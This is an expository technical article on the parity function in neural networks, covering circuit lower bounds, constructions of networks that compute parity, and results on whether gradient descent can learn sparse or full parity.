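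Hidden units can create high-order interactions even when every connection joins just two units. *Dense Associative Memories with Analog Circuits* also covers XOR, with three visible units, four hidden units (one for each row of the table) and connections only between visible and hidden units. The bits are 0 and 1 here. If the hidden units settle much faster than the visible ones, they drop out of the equations and leave an energy that depends on the visible units alone:

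E = −(1/β) log Σ exp(−½β × squared distance to each stored row)

β is a positive constant that controls how strongly the nearest row dominates. Write t for exp(−β/2), which lies between 0 and 1. A stored row differs from itself in no bits and from the other three in two bits each, so the sum is 1 + 3t². A row with the wrong output differs from three of the stored rows in one bit and from the fourth in three, so the sum is 3t + t³. The difference is 1 − 3t + 3t² − t³, which is (1 − t)³ and always positive. The right answers therefore have lower energy whatever the value of β.

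### What order does not mean

The order of parity is a property of the function when written as a polynomial in its input bits. It doesn't determine the size or shape of a network that computes parity.

The order of an interaction is different from the number of layers needed to compute it. A single hidden layer of threshold units is enough to compute parity. The units test for "at least one 1", "at least two 1s" and so on, and adding their outputs with alternating signs gives the parity. Each test has order 1 but depends on the whole string, so the theorem still holds. The networks of Peri and colleagues need more layers for longer strings only because multiplying pairs is their sole source of nonlinearity. *Dense Associative Memories with Analog Circuits* argues that parity's order-L interaction prevents shallow models from representing it efficiently. That is true of models whose units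 each depend on a few bits, but not of shallow networks in general.

Order is also different from the number of steps. The slip procedure takes L steps, each an XOR, which is an interaction of order 2. XORing the bits in pairs, then the results in pairs, and so on, takes three rounds for an 8-bit string. Both procedures compute the same order-8 function from order-2 steps, because substituting one order-2 formula into another and multiplying out gives higher-order terms.

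The number of parameters is an equally unreliable guide to the order of an interaction. The polynomial for 8-bit parity has one term when the bits are written as signs (±1) and 255 when they are written as zeros and ones, but its order is 8 in both cases. The parity of 3 bits out of 100 has order 3, however long it takes to find those bits.

The order depends on what counts as an input and on the arithmetic. If the network also receives the parity of the first L − 1 bits, the answer is the XOR of that parity and the last bit, so it has order 2. In arithmetic modulo 2, where 1 + 1 = 0, parity is x₁ + x₂ + … + x_L and has degree 1. Parity of L bits has order L in ordinary arithmetic, which neural networks use.

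## How large must a network be to compute parity?

Decision trees and shallow circuits of AND and OR gates cannot represent parity efficiently, but neural networks with one hidden layer can, because a single unit can sum its inputs and so count how many of them are 1.

### Models that need exponential size

A decision tree tests one bit at a time, uses each result to choose the next bit, and outputs the label at the leaf it reaches. Since any L − 1 bits of an L-bit string give no information about its parity, every path to a leaf must test all L bits, and only one string follows each path. The tree therefore needs 2ᴸ leaves, which is 256 for 8 bits and about 1.3 × 10³⁰ for 100 bits.

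An OR of ANDs does little better. Each AND specifies the values of certain bits, and the formula is true if at least one AND is satisfied. For three bits, parity needs four ANDs, one each for 001, 010, 100 and 111. An AND that left out a bit would accept strings of both parities, so each AND must include every bit and can accept only one string. The formula therefore needs one AND for each of the 2ᴸ⁻¹ odd strings of L bits, which comes to 128 ANDs for 8 bits and 6.3 × 10²⁹ for 100.

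A third level of gates greatly reduces the number of gates needed. If 100 bits are split into ten blocks of ten, the parity of each block is an AND of 512 ORs, and so is its negation, which makes 10,240 ORs for the ten blocks. The parity of the ten block parities is an OR of 512 ANDs. The ANDs from the two stages are adjacent, so they merge, and the circuit has three levels and 10,753 gates.

Further levels keep helping, but by a limited amount. Håstad, in *Almost Optimal Lower Bounds for Small Depth Circuits*, proved that an AND/OR circuit with d levels needs a number of gates that grows exponentially in the (d − 1)th root of L. Splitting the bits into blocks, as above, gives circuits of nearly this size. Beame (2008), in *Lower bounds for constant-depth circuits*, states the bound with an explicit constant:

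size ≥ 2^(L^(1/(d−1)) / 17)

The constant 17 makes this bound useless for short strings. For a circuit with three levels, the bound is only two gates at 100 bits, but about 5 × 10¹⁷ at a million bits.

The proof removes one level of the circuit at a time:

1. Suppose the two levels nearest the input are ORs of small ANDs. Fix most of the bits at random and leave the rest free.
2. A single wrong value makes an AND false, so most of the ANDs disappear. With high probability, a short decision tree can compute what is left of each OR of ANDs.
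3. A short decision tree can also be written as an AND of small ORs. Its ANDs merge with the ANDs on the level above, so the circuit loses a level.
4. The free bits still have to be combined by full parity, or by its opposite, because fixing bits can do no more than flip the answer.
5. Repeat until two levels are left. These have small ANDs or small ORs, but two-level parity needs every AND or OR to mention every free bit.

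Step 2 is Håstad's switching lemma. In Beame's version, if each AND reads at most r bits and ℓ of the L bits stay free, the chance that the decision tree has to read s or more bits is below (8ℓr/(L − ℓ))ˢ. With L = 10,000, r = 5 and ℓ = 100, the chance that it has to read ten or more bits is less than 1 in 8,600.

Small circuits of this kind cannot even approximate parity well. A circuit's correlation with parity is the share of strings it gets right minus the share it gets wrong. In *On the correlation of parity and small-depth circuits* (2012), Håstad proved that this correlation is at most 2^(−cL/(log S)^(d−1)) for a circuit with d levels and S gates, where c is a positive constant. The best linear model gets 54% of 100-bit strings right, a correlation of 0.08, and its correlation shrinks only in proportion to 1/√L. On long enough strings, one threshold unit therefore beats every AND/OR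 circuit of fixed depth and moderate size.

### One hidden layer that counts

Full parity is a symmetric function, meaning it depends only on how many bits are 1. A threshold unit can test that number directly, because it adds its inputs and outputs 1 if the total reaches a set value and 0 otherwise.

One construction uses L hidden threshold units, each reading every bit with weight 1. Unit j fires when the string has at least j ones. The output sums the units with weights +1, −1, +1, −1 and so on.

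Suppose the string has three 1s, for example 10010100. Units 1, 2 and 3 fire and the other five do not, so the output is 1 − 1 + 1 = 1, the correct parity. A fourth 1 would also make unit 4 fire, and the output would drop to 0. Each extra 1 switches on one more unit, which changes the output from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0.

The same network can compute any symmetric function f if the output weight of hidden unit j is f(j) − f(j − 1) and the output has a constant f(0). For L-bit parity, each hidden unit has L weights and a threshold, and the output has L weights and a constant, so the network has (L + 1)² parameters. That is 81 for 8 bits and 10,201 for 100 bits.

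Modern networks mostly use ReLU units. Peri and colleagues prove that one hidden layer of L ReLU units is also enough, and that the same network can handle every shorter length. They write the bits as ±1, set every input weight to 1 and place the biases between the L + 1 possible sums of the bits. Each sum then gives one linear equation for the output weights. The equations are triangular, so they can always be solved one after another.

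In the solution for 0/1 bits, unit j outputs m − j + 1 for a string with m ones, or 0 if that is negative. The output weights are +1, −2, +2, −2 and so on. For three ones, the first three units output 3, 2 and 1, and the weighted sum is 3 − 4 + 2 = 1. For four ones, the weighted sum is 4 − 6 + 4 − 2 = 0.

None of these weights is large, but the network relies on large numbers cancelling. For a string of 100 ones, the positive and negative contributions add up to 10,000 in absolute value and must cancel to exactly 0. Independent random errors of about 0.04% in the output weights would typically shift the total by 0.5, enough to confuse an even count with an odd one. The threshold network can tolerate random errors of a few per cent, because its contributions add up to only 100. If the output must also be confident, with a score of +M for one answer and −M for the other, the ReLU weights grow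 in magnitude to 2M for the first unit and 4M for the rest.

Input noise is a problem for both networks. The output has to change direction at every whole-number count, so miscounting by one reverses the answer. Independent noise of 0.05 on each of 100 bits typically moves the total by 0.5, which is halfway to the next count.

### Fewer than L units

If the input to every hidden unit depends only on the number of ones, a ReLU layer needs at least L − 1 units to compute parity on strings of length L. The score for "odd" minus the score for "even" is then a piecewise linear function of the number of ones, and each unit adds at most one kink. This function must change sign L times as the number of ones goes from 0 to L. Each linear piece can cross zero only once, so the function needs at least L pieces, which requires at least L − 1 kinks.

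*Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition* (Huang and Li, 2025) proves a similar bound for adding numbers modulo any p, and parity is the case p = 2. The networks have one hidden layer without biases and receive only the number of times each token occurs. Their width must be at least (L − p)/(p + 2), which for parity is (L − 2)/4, or 25 units for 100 bits. This bound is weaker than the L − 1 above but holds for every p.

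Without biases, these ReLU networks also cannot compute parity correctly at both an odd and an even length. Multiplying all the counts by a positive number multiplies every score by that number, so the highest score stays the highest. The counts for seven ones and eight ones differ only by such a factor, so the network gives both strings the same answer, although their parities differ. Networks with biases do not have this limitation.

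If the network uses sine units instead of ReLUs, its width need not grow with the input length. The function sin(πm + π/2) is +1 when m is even and −1 when it is odd, so one unit can alternate as often as necessary. Huang and Li prove that two sine units are enough for any fixed length and, with biases, for all lengths at once. The need for about L units therefore applies to units that bend once, such as ReLUs, and not to one-hidden-layer networks in general.

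Threshold units can also give different bits different weights, and then the argument about kinks no longer applies, but a geometric one does. Each string is a corner of an L-dimensional cube, and an edge joins any two strings that differ in one bit. A threshold unit divides the cube with a flat cut, or hyperplane. The two ends of an edge have opposite parities, so at least one first-layer unit must respond differently to them, or the later layers would receive identical values for both. The first-layer units' hyperplanes must therefore together cut every edge. Yehuda and Yehudayoff (2021), in *Slicing the hypercube is not easy*, point out that this holds for threshold networks of any depth. The argument assumes that only the first layer reads the input.

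Fewer than L hyperplanes can be enough to cut every edge of an L-dimensional cube. Mike Paterson found around 1971 that five are enough for six dimensions. Soiffer, Itty and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Upper Bounds for Slicing the Hypercube*, found eight that cut all 5,120 edges of the ten-dimensional cube, by combining ideas from search programs that a language model had written. Small solutions can be joined into larger ones, so about 4L/5 hyperplanes are enough in general, or 80 for 100 bits.

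In the other direction, Sauermann and Xu (2025), in *Improved lower bound for hypercube edge slicing*, prove that the number must grow at least as fast as L to the power 13/19, apart from logarithmic factors. Their bound includes a factor of 10⁻¹¹, so it is too small to be informative for strings of practical length. Mathematicians conjecture that the true growth is proportional to L.

These results limit what the cutting argument can prove, but they do not give a parity network with 80 units. Cutting every edge separates strings that differ in one bit, but two strings that differ in three bits also have opposite parities, and the first layer might still give the same output for both.

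If no weight is negative, the first layer needs at least L hyperplanes, so the counting construction has the smallest possible first layer among such networks. *Nondegenerate hyperplane covers of the hypercube* (2025) shows that the number of hyperplanes must also grow in proportion to L if the weights are whole numbers of bounded size.

The number of connections is similarly hard to reduce. Yehuda and Yehudayoff show that a threshold network with one hidden layer needs at least on the order of L^1.51 connections to compute parity. They also cite a result by Paturi and Saks that raises this bound to about L²/(log L)² for whole-number weights with about log L digits. The counting network has L² connections into its hidden layer, so there is little room for improvement with weights of that size.

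### What depth buys

A deeper network can combine the bits in stages, with a balanced tree of XORs. For 10110110, the first round takes the pairs 10, 11, 01 and 10 and gives 1, 0, 1 and 1. The next round gives 1 and 0, and the last gives the parity, 1.

Each XOR replaces two values with one, so L bits always take L − 1 gates. The depth is log₂ L, rounded up, which is three rounds for 8 bits and seven for 100. No circuit of two-input gates can be shallower, because after d rounds a value can depend on at most 2ᵈ bits.

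Each gate can be a ReLU network with two inputs, two hidden units and one output. This is the two-bit case of the construction above and has nine parameters. The tree then has 9(L − 1) parameters, which is 891 for 100 bits, compared with 10,201 for the network with a single hidden layer.

Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness*, build the tree without any nonlinear function. They represent the bit 0 by the pair (1, 0) and the bit 1 by (0, 1). A gate that receives (a₀, a₁) and (b₀, b₁) outputs (a₀b₀ + a₁b₁, a₀b₁ + a₁b₀), which represents their XOR in the same way. Each output is a sum of products of two inputs, and each gate has eight adjustable weights. Their main concern is whether gradient descent can find such a small network, which its existence does not guarantee.

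The gates can also be wider, as in Malach's tree of k-bit parities, where a larger k means fewer gates and fewer rounds. For 100 bits and k = 10, eleven gates in two rounds are enough. If each gate is a counting network with ten hidden units, the whole tree has 110 hidden units and 1,331 parameters. That is about as many units as the single hidden layer has, but about an eighth of the parameters, because each unit has ten inputs instead of 100.

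Deep networks of threshold gates can be even smaller. Malach cites a 1961 result by Kautz that about log L gates can compute parity. One way is to compute the number of ones in binary, starting with the most significant digit. For an 8-bit string, the first gate tests whether there are at least 8 ones. The second tests whether at least 4 remain after subtracting 8 if the first gate fired. The third and fourth test for 2 and 1 in the same way, after subtracting the values of all earlier gates that fired. The last gate's output is the parity. With five ones, the gates output 0, 1, 0 and 1.

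This takes four gates for 8 bits and seven for 100. It does not contradict the cutting argument, because here every gate receives both the input and the outputs of earlier gates. The gates run in sequence, so the depth also grows with log L.

### Reusing one gate

The slip procedure applies the same XOR at every position, so a network that runs it needs to store only one gate. If p(t) is the parity of the first t bits and x(t) is the bit at position t, then

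p(t) = p(t−1) + x(t) − 2p(t−1)x(t), with p(0) = 0

This is the formula for two-bit parity, with the running parity as one of the two bits.

A recurrent network can compute parity with the nine parameters of the two-bit gate, however long the string is. It is slower than the tree, taking 100 steps for 100 bits where the tree takes seven rounds. A tree that used the same weights at every gate would also have only nine different parameters, but it would have to hold up to L/2 intermediate results at once, while the recurrent network holds one.

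The gate has to be accurate because its output becomes the next input. The formula carries any error in p forward without shrinking it. If p is 0.1 when it should be 0, the next 1 in the string turns it into 0.9 instead of 1. New errors can therefore build up over a long string. A threshold after each step prevents this by rounding p to 0 or 1.

### Constant depth and the class TC0

The class AC0 contains the problems that circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates can solve with a fixed number of levels and a number of gates that grows no faster than some power of L. Each AND or OR gate may read any number of inputs. Parity is not in AC0, because Håstad's bound grows faster than any power of L when the number of levels is fixed. In the early 1980s, Ajtai and, independently, Furst, Saxe and Sipser had already proved that parity is not in AC0.

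TC0 is AC0 with threshold gates added. It contains parity because the counting network has two levels and L + 1 gates, which are the L hidden units and a final gate that tests whether the alternating sum is at least 1. Small AND/OR circuits of fixed depth cannot replace threshold gates, because substituting them into the counting network would put parity in AC0, which does not contain it.

Theorists often use TC0 to model neural networks with a fixed number of layers. Parity is in TC0, so a network of fixed depth can compute full parity if its units can count precisely and its layers can grow with the input. But TC0 allows a different circuit for every input length, and the counting network for 100 bits has no unit to detect 101 ones. Parity's membership in TC0 therefore does not guarantee a single network that works at all lengths, or show whether the attention in a transformer can do the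 counting.

### Higher-order networks and the parameter count

Peri, Carletti and colleagues (2026) report in *Spectral Higher-Order Neural Networks* that their networks, which multiply pairs of inputs, can represent polynomials up to degree 2^(N−1) with N layers, counting the input. Longer strings therefore need more layers. Parity of 8 bits, a polynomial of degree 8, needs four layers, and parity of 100 bits needs eight.

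Peri and colleagues regard this limit as an advantage because the designer can choose the number of layers to control how complicated a function the network can fit.

The difficulty with such networks has been the number of weights, which grows with N³ between two layers of N units because each pair of inputs has a separate weight for each output. The spectral version replaces each pair weight with a fixed random number multiplied by the difference of two trainable numbers, one belonging to the pair and the other to the output unit. This leaves 3N²/2 + 5N/2 trainable parameters between the two layers, which is 116 for N = 8 and 15,250 for N = 100, compared with 360 and 515,100 when every pair weight is trained separately.

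The table compares the parameters of the networks in this section. The entries for the higher-order networks apply when every layer is as wide as the input.

| Network | Rounds of computation, L = 8 / L = 100 | Parameters, L = 8 | Parameters, L = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer that counts (threshold or ReLU) | 2 / 2 | 81 | 10,201 |
| Threshold gates that find the binary digits | 4 / 7 | 42 | 728 |
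| Balanced tree of XORs | 3 / 7 | 63 | 891 |
| One XOR reused at every bit | 8 / 100 | 9 | 9 |
| Higher-order, a weight for every pair | 3 / 7 | 1,080 | 3,605,700 |
| Higher-order, spectral | 3 / 7 | 348 | 106,750 |

Layers of width L are enough when each pair weight can be set separately, since the units can then multiply the signs in pairs, as in the tree. They may not be enough in the spectral version, where training cannot do this. Peri and colleagues used 128 hidden units in their parity experiments, for strings of at most 17 bits.

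At 100 bits, even the spectral network has about ten times as many parameters as the counting network. Its first step has a trainable parameter for each of the 5,050 products of two inputs, including squares, while the tree of XORs needs only 50 of those products in its first round.

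## Can gradient descent find the parity rule?

Networks of modest size can compute parity, but gradient descent has to find suitable weights through many small changes. The difficulty depends on the target. For subset parity, the network has to learn which bits matter. Full parity depends on every bit, so there is no subset to find, but ordinary training still often fails on long strings.

### Searching for an unknown subset

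There are 19,600 ways to choose 3 positions out of 50. Suppose the right ones are 2, 3 and 7, and a learner tries 2, 3 and 8. The two parities differ exactly when bits 7 and 8 differ, which happens on half of all strings, so the guess matches the labels 50% of the time. Every other wrong subset also scores 50%, so the score doesn't show whether a guess is close. A learner that relies on these scores has to try subsets one by one, about 9,800 on average.

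The problem is easy for an algorithm that treats the examples as equations. Let vᵢ be 1 if position i belongs to the subset and 0 if not. Each example then gives a linear equation in the unknown v's:

v₁x₁ + v₂x₂ + … + v_Lx_L = label (mod 2)

If the three-bit inputs 110, 011 and 111 have labels 1, 1 and 0, the equations modulo 2 are v₁ + v₂ = 1, v₂ + v₃ = 1 and v₁ + v₂ + v₃ = 0. Subtracting the first from the third gives v₃ = 1, so v₂ = 0 and v₁ = 1, and the subset is positions 1 and 3.

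For strings of L bits, Gaussian elimination needs L linearly independent examples to identify the subset, whatever its size. When L = 50, about 52 random strings are enough on average. If the subset has k = 3 bits, no method can always succeed with fewer than 15 examples, because 14 yes-or-no labels can distinguish at most 16,384 of the 19,600 possible subsets.

Gaussian elimination fails if some labels are wrong. With 1,000 bits and 1% of labels wrong, the chance that the roughly 1,000 examples it needs are all labelled correctly is about 1 in 23,000. As Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) explain in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, researchers believe that learning sparse parity with even a little noise takes a number of steps that grows as L raised to a power proportional to k, and several encryption schemes depend on this being true.

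### How much signal the gradient carries

Gradient descent changes each weight in the direction given by the gradient, rather than trying out subsets. Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017) proved in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* that for parities the gradient hardly depends on which subset is correct.

The Walsh expansion shows why the gradient depends so weakly on the target parity when strings are long. For a single weight, let g be the rate at which the network's output changes with that weight. With the square loss, the only part of the gradient that depends on the target is, up to a constant factor, the average of g times the target parity over all strings of length L. This average is the Walsh weight of g on the target subset. The squares of all 2ᴸ Walsh weights add up to the average of g², so if the target subset is chosen uniformly at random, the expected square of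 its Walsh weight is the average of g² divided by 2ᴸ.

If G² is the average of g² summed over all the network's weights, the expected squared signal in the whole gradient is at most G²/2ᴸ. At 30 bits, the signal is typically about 33,000 times smaller than G. If the learner knows that k = 3 and L = 50, there are only 19,600 candidate rules, and the signal is typically about 140 times smaller than G.

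The argument applies to any architecture, so a deeper or wider network doesn't avoid the problem. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer of 10L ReLU units, enough to represent every subset parity. Accuracy after a fixed amount of training fell as L grew, and at around 30 bits it stayed at chance.

A tiny signal does not by itself prove that training must fail. In *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, Abbe and Sandon (2020) point out that the bound concerns the gradient averaged over all strings. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) instead uses the gradient on a few labelled examples at a time, and a suitable algorithm can reconstruct the parity from these. With a specially designed network and starting weights, SGD can carry out Gaussian elimination, though such a network would have no other practical use.

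### The statistical query bound

Michael Kearns formalised the limits of learning from averages in 1998 with the statistical query model. In this model, the learner chooses a function of the string and its label, with values between −1 and 1. It receives only the function's average over all strings, accurate to within τ, and never sees individual examples.

The answer to any query is the sum of a part that is the same for every target and a correlation with the target parity. The squares of these correlations, over all subsets, add up to at most 1, so at most 1/τ² subsets can shift the answer by more than τ. For all other subsets, the learner may receive the same uninformative reply. With τ = 0.1, each query rules out at most 100 subsets. Finding 3 positions out of 50 then takes about 196 queries, but finding a subset of unknown size of the same 50 positions takes about 10¹³.

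In general, the number of queries divided by τ² must be at least on the order of Lᵏ. This bound limits gradient descent because each component of the average gradient is a statistical query. Estimating it from a batch of B random examples gives an error of about 1/√B, so larger batches correspond to a smaller τ. Gaussian elimination is not subject to the bound because it uses each example exactly instead of averaging.

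The bound assumes that all bits are random and equally likely to be 0 or 1. If each bit is instead 1 with probability 0.25, the parity of bits 2, 3 and 8 agrees with the parity of bits 2, 3 and 7 on 62.5% of strings, while the parity of three other bits agrees on 50.8%. A guess with two correct positions now scores better than a guess with none, so a learner can improve step by step.

*The informativeness of the gradient revisited* (2025) extends the weak-gradient result to many other families of targets, with the same exception for carefully chosen input distributions. In *Learning with Shallow Neural Networks on Cluster-Structured Features* (2026), the target is the parity of three hidden signs and the inputs are clustered. The number of examples a two-layer network needed barely grew with the number of input variables.

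### Progress beneath a flat loss

Barak and colleagues asked how close ordinary training comes to the statistical query bound when the bits are uniformly random. They trained networks on fresh strings at every step, with L = 10, 20 or 30 and k = 2, 3 or 4. The networks included feed-forward networks with one hidden layer of 10 to 1,000 units, single units with a sinusoidal activation function, and PolyNets, which multiply k weighted sums of the input. They also tested small transformers.

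At least one of four learning rates led to perfect accuracy on 8,192 test strings in at least a fifth of the runs, for every combination of L and k and for batches of 1 to 1,024 strings, except that transformers needed batches of at least 16. The number of steps grew roughly as L raised to a power proportional to k, consistent with the bound. This scaling held only for small problems, because the power rose on longer strings.

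The loss typically stayed flat for a long time and then dropped suddenly. Barak and colleagues found evidence that this was not a random search eventually hitting the right subset. A random search would succeed almost immediately in some runs, but none of their million runs did. Runs that began from the same weights finished at similar times even when trained on different strings. Widening the network stopped helping beyond a certain point, whereas a random search would speed up with every additional unit.

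Their explanation starts from a single ReLU unit whose weights are all 1. In sign form, the gradient for weight i is, apart from its sign, the average of

(target parity) × sᵢ × (1 if the signs add up to at least 0, otherwise 0)

Multiplying the parity by sᵢ removes bit i if it belongs to the subset, leaving a parity of k − 1 bits, and otherwise adds it, giving a parity of k + 1 bits. The last factor in the gradient is essentially the majority function, so the gradient is half of majority's Walsh coefficient on k − 1 or k + 1 bits. Majority has larger coefficients on smaller subsets, so the network's weights on positions in the subset receive larger updates.

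The exact formula for majority gives these values for 51 bits:

| k | Gradient at a relevant bit | Gradient at any other bit | Examples at which sampling noise equals the relevant signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.056 | 0.0011 | about 160 |
| 4 | 0.0011 | 0.00007 | about 380,000 |

With enough examples in a batch, the absolute values of the gradients reveal which bits matter in a single step. The number of examples required grows like Lᵏ⁻¹. Barak and colleagues used this to prove that SGD can train a ReLU network with one hidden layer to learn k-bit parities, and that the network's width depends on k but hardly on L. The proof assumes starting weights of ±1 and batches of about Lᵏ examples. It covers only even k, because the majority of an odd number of bits has no Fourier weight on subsets of even size. Their experiments succeeded under much looser conditions.

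A simplified PolyNet shows why the loss stays flat. Its input is 300 bits in three blocks of 100, with one relevant bit in each block, and it multiplies three weighted sums, one per block. All weights start at 1. On average, only the three relevant weights change, and each grows at a rate equal to the product of the other two, so all three follow w = 1/(1 − t), where t runs from 0 to 1.

In each block, the other 99 weights add noise with a typical size of about 10. The relevant weight has to reach a similar size before the sign of the block's sum usually matches the relevant bit. This gives approximately the following course of training:

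| Share of training time | Relevant weights | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 50.0% |
| 67% | 3 | 50.7% |
| 90% | 10 | 66% |
| 95% | 20 | 94% |
| 97.5% | 40 | over 99.9% |

The relevant weights triple during the plateau, while the accuracy barely changes. Barak and colleagues prove that, if k is at least 3, the plateau takes up almost all of training as the blocks get longer. In ordinary networks, they found that the largest change in any weight since the start of training grew during the plateau in a way that it did not when they trained on random labels. A flat loss curve is therefore weak evidence that a network will never learn a sparse parity, because the run may have stopped too early.

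### Fewer examples and fewer parameters

The theorem of Barak and colleagues requires about Lᵏ⁺¹ examples in total, more than the statistical query bound. Each example supplies one query for each of a unit's L input weights, so the bound of Lᵏ queries corresponds to about Lᵏ⁻¹ examples. Kou, Gu and colleagues (2024) closed this gap in *Matching the Statistical Query Lower Bound for k-Sparse Parity Problems*. For L = 50 and k = 3, ignoring constants and logarithms, their result reduces the requirement from 6.25 million examples to 2,500.

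One study trained a network with sign SGD, which moves every weight by the same amount and takes only the direction from the gradient. In the study's version, a weight is left alone if its gradient is below a threshold, so most irrelevant weights receive no update and weight decay shrinks them towards zero. The number of hidden units needed grows exponentially with k, the number of bits in the parity, but does not grow with the input length L. Training takes about log L steps.

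The conditions are favourable, however. Each hidden unit raises its weighted sum to the power k, so the network's designer has to know the subset size, k. The weights start at ±1, and the output weights stay fixed during training.

Other methods need even fewer examples but much more computation. Kou and colleagues cite one that needs only about L examples, with a network width and number of steps that grow exponentially with L. *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories* (2026) studies a related tradeoff, in which a wider network compensates for less precise gradients.

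Attention can reduce the number of trainable parameters. A feed-forward network's first layer has a separate weight for each input bit, so its size grows at least in proportion to L. *Transformers Provably Learn Sparse XOR with Polylogarithmic Parameters* (Han and Ghoshdastidar, 2025) studies a one-layer transformer with two attention heads (separate attention calculations), where the target is the XOR of two unknown bits.

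Each position has a fixed random vector of m numbers. Each of the two heads has one trainable vector of the same length and attends most to the positions whose vectors are most similar to its own. The network multiplies the two heads' results and reverses the sign. Training changes only the 2m numbers in the heads' vectors, and Han and Ghoshdastidar prove that m = (log L)⁴ is enough.

A single gradient step can be enough to find the parity rule. The gradient pulls both attention heads towards the two relevant positions with a strength of about 1/L², and less strongly towards the others. A very large learning rate turns this difference into nearly complete attention to the relevant positions. The heads start as exact opposites, so each settles on a different bit. In experiments with 30 bits, the usual softmax attention learned the rule reliably, while two simplified kinds of attention failed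 in roughly half or more of the runs.

The saving in parameters is limited, because (log L)⁴, with natural logarithms, is smaller than L only above about 5,500 bits. Smaller vectors were enough in the experiments, however, which used strings of up to 512 bits. The parameter count also leaves out the fixed position vectors. The output step already contains the multiplication, so the network only has to find the two positions, not learn XOR. The proof requires more than L⁴ examples, which Han and Ghoshdastidar consider a loose bound, and it does not extend to k greater than 2.

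### When the target is full parity

None of the bounds on unknown subsets applies to full parity. They show that some parity in a large family must be hard to find, but full parity is the only member of its family, so a learner in the statistical query model can output it without making any queries. Families of nearly full parities are also small. There are only 50 ways to leave out one of 50 bits, compared with 1.3 × 10¹⁴ ways to leave out 25.

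Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that a suitable LSTM learns full parity. A feed-forward network can also learn it if all its first-layer weights start at 1, because the hidden units then receive the number of ones. But these choices build in part of the answer, so they don't show whether a network can learn parity from ordinary random starting weights.

Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues (2024) showed in *Learning High-Degree Parities* that whether gradient descent learns full parity depends on how the initial weights are drawn. It does if every first-layer weight starts as +1 or −1 with equal probability, but not if the weights come from a Gaussian distribution, the bell curve that most experimenters use.

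The difference comes from whether a hidden unit's weighted sum determines the string's parity. Suppose the unit's weights and the L input bits are all ±1, and let D be the number of positions where the weight and the input have opposite signs. The weighted sum is L − 2D. Flipping any input bit changes D by one, so D switches between odd and even whenever the string's parity changes. The sum therefore determines the string's parity, even though the weights are random. With Gaussian weights, strings of opposite parity can have almost the same sum.

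With ±1 weights, Abbe and colleagues prove that a single step of gradient descent on the output weights is enough to learn parity, with the hidden layer left unchanged. The proof requires on the order of L⁴ ReLU units, or L² if the units' outputs are capped. It uses the correlation loss, which is the negative of the network's output times the correct sign. They also prove that SGD on both layers succeeds with the hinge loss, a standard classification loss.

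They then added Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the ±1 weights. Learning provably still succeeds if σ is at most about 1/L and fails if σ is a large enough constant. In an experiment with 50 bits and three hidden layers, accuracy fell as σ increased. Some learning occurred at σ = 0.1 and 0.2, but not on longer strings. This is roughly as expected, because the noise shifts the weighted sum by about σ√L, while strings of opposite parity have sums at least 2 apart. At 50 bits and σ = 0.1, the shift is about 0.7.

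The ±1 start seems to be a special case, since other discrete starting weights failed too. Abbe and colleagues tried setting some of the ±1 weights to zero and choosing weights from −2, −1, 1 and 2. In both cases a unit's sum no longer determines the full parity. A bit with weight 0 doesn't affect the sum, and flipping a bit with weight ±2 changes the sum by 4, which leaves the odd-or-even pattern unchanged.

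### Why Gaussian weights give no signal

Shoshani and Shamir (2025), in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*, proved that the failure occurs in networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units for any sufficiently large fixed subset of the bits, including all L bits. They use perturbed gradient descent, which computes the exact average gradient and adds Gaussian noise at each step. The weights start from a Gaussian distribution, and the loss is the correlation loss, which is 0 for a network that always outputs zero and −1 for a network that computes parity.

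The loss provably stays exponentially close to 0 unless the number of steps or another quantity, such as the width, is exponentially large in the size of the subset. Networks of this kind can represent parity, so the failure is in training.

The gradient for a hidden weight again depends on a Walsh weight, this time of the function that tests whether the unit's weighted sum is above zero. If the unit's weights are all equal in size, the Walsh weight on the full set of bits is fairly large, at 0.056 for 51 bits and 0.040 for 101. For Gaussian weights, Shoshani and Shamir prove that the average squared Walsh weight on a subset of size k is below 6e^(−k/4). The typical Walsh weight on the full set is therefore below 0.0042 for 51 bits and below 0.000009 for 101.

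The signal is so small that noise dominates every step and the weights move at random. Some regions have large gradients, such as the area around equal weights, but a random walk is very unlikely to reach them in a reasonable number of steps.

The theorem's constants are loose enough that, with 1,000 hidden units, a million steps and noise of standard deviation 1, it applies only to strings of about 2,200 bits or more. Training runs fail on far shorter strings, so the theorem explains why parity gets harder to learn as strings get longer but doesn't predict the length at which training starts to fail.

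Shoshani and Shamir obtained a similar result for the square loss, but only for a single ReLU unit. Their proof also doesn't cover SGD on individual examples, which is how people usually train networks. They conjecture that parity is hard for SGD with a very broad class of architectures, but not all, because some specially designed networks can run Gaussian elimination.

### Slow without bad local minima

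Furman and colleagues show that training can fail for reasons other than getting trapped in a local minimum, a point where every small change increases the loss although better weights exist elsewhere. They studied tree tensor networks, which generalise their tree of XOR gates built from sums of products and have trainable weights in every gate.

They prove that for any target such a network can represent, every local minimum of the average square loss is a global minimum, provided that no weights with a smaller sum of squares produce the same outputs. Training with very small steps preserves this condition if it holds at the start. Even without the condition, there is always a path from a bad point to a lower loss along which the loss never rises. They checked the main theorems in Lean, a proof assistant.

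The target can be full parity, so bad local minima of this kind cannot be what makes parity hard for these networks. The difficulty may instead come from saddle points, where the gradient is zero but some direction still leads downhill. If every weight in the tree is ½, each gate's output does not depend on its inputs, and the network gives both answers equal scores. Furman and colleagues describe this point as halfway to learning parity, although a network there performs only at chance.

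Training can lower the loss only by changing all L/2 gates that read the input, because parity depends on every bit and a gate still at ½ passes on no information about its two bits. If each gate has moved by a small amount ε, the improvement is a product of at least L/2 such amounts. Furman and colleagues prove that moving a distance r from this point can lower the loss by at most a constant times r to the power L/2 + 1. For r = 0.1, this power of r is 10⁻⁵ at 8 bits and 10⁻⁵¹ at 100 bits. The loss decreases along some path from this point, but too slowly at first for gradient descent to follow it in any reasonable time.

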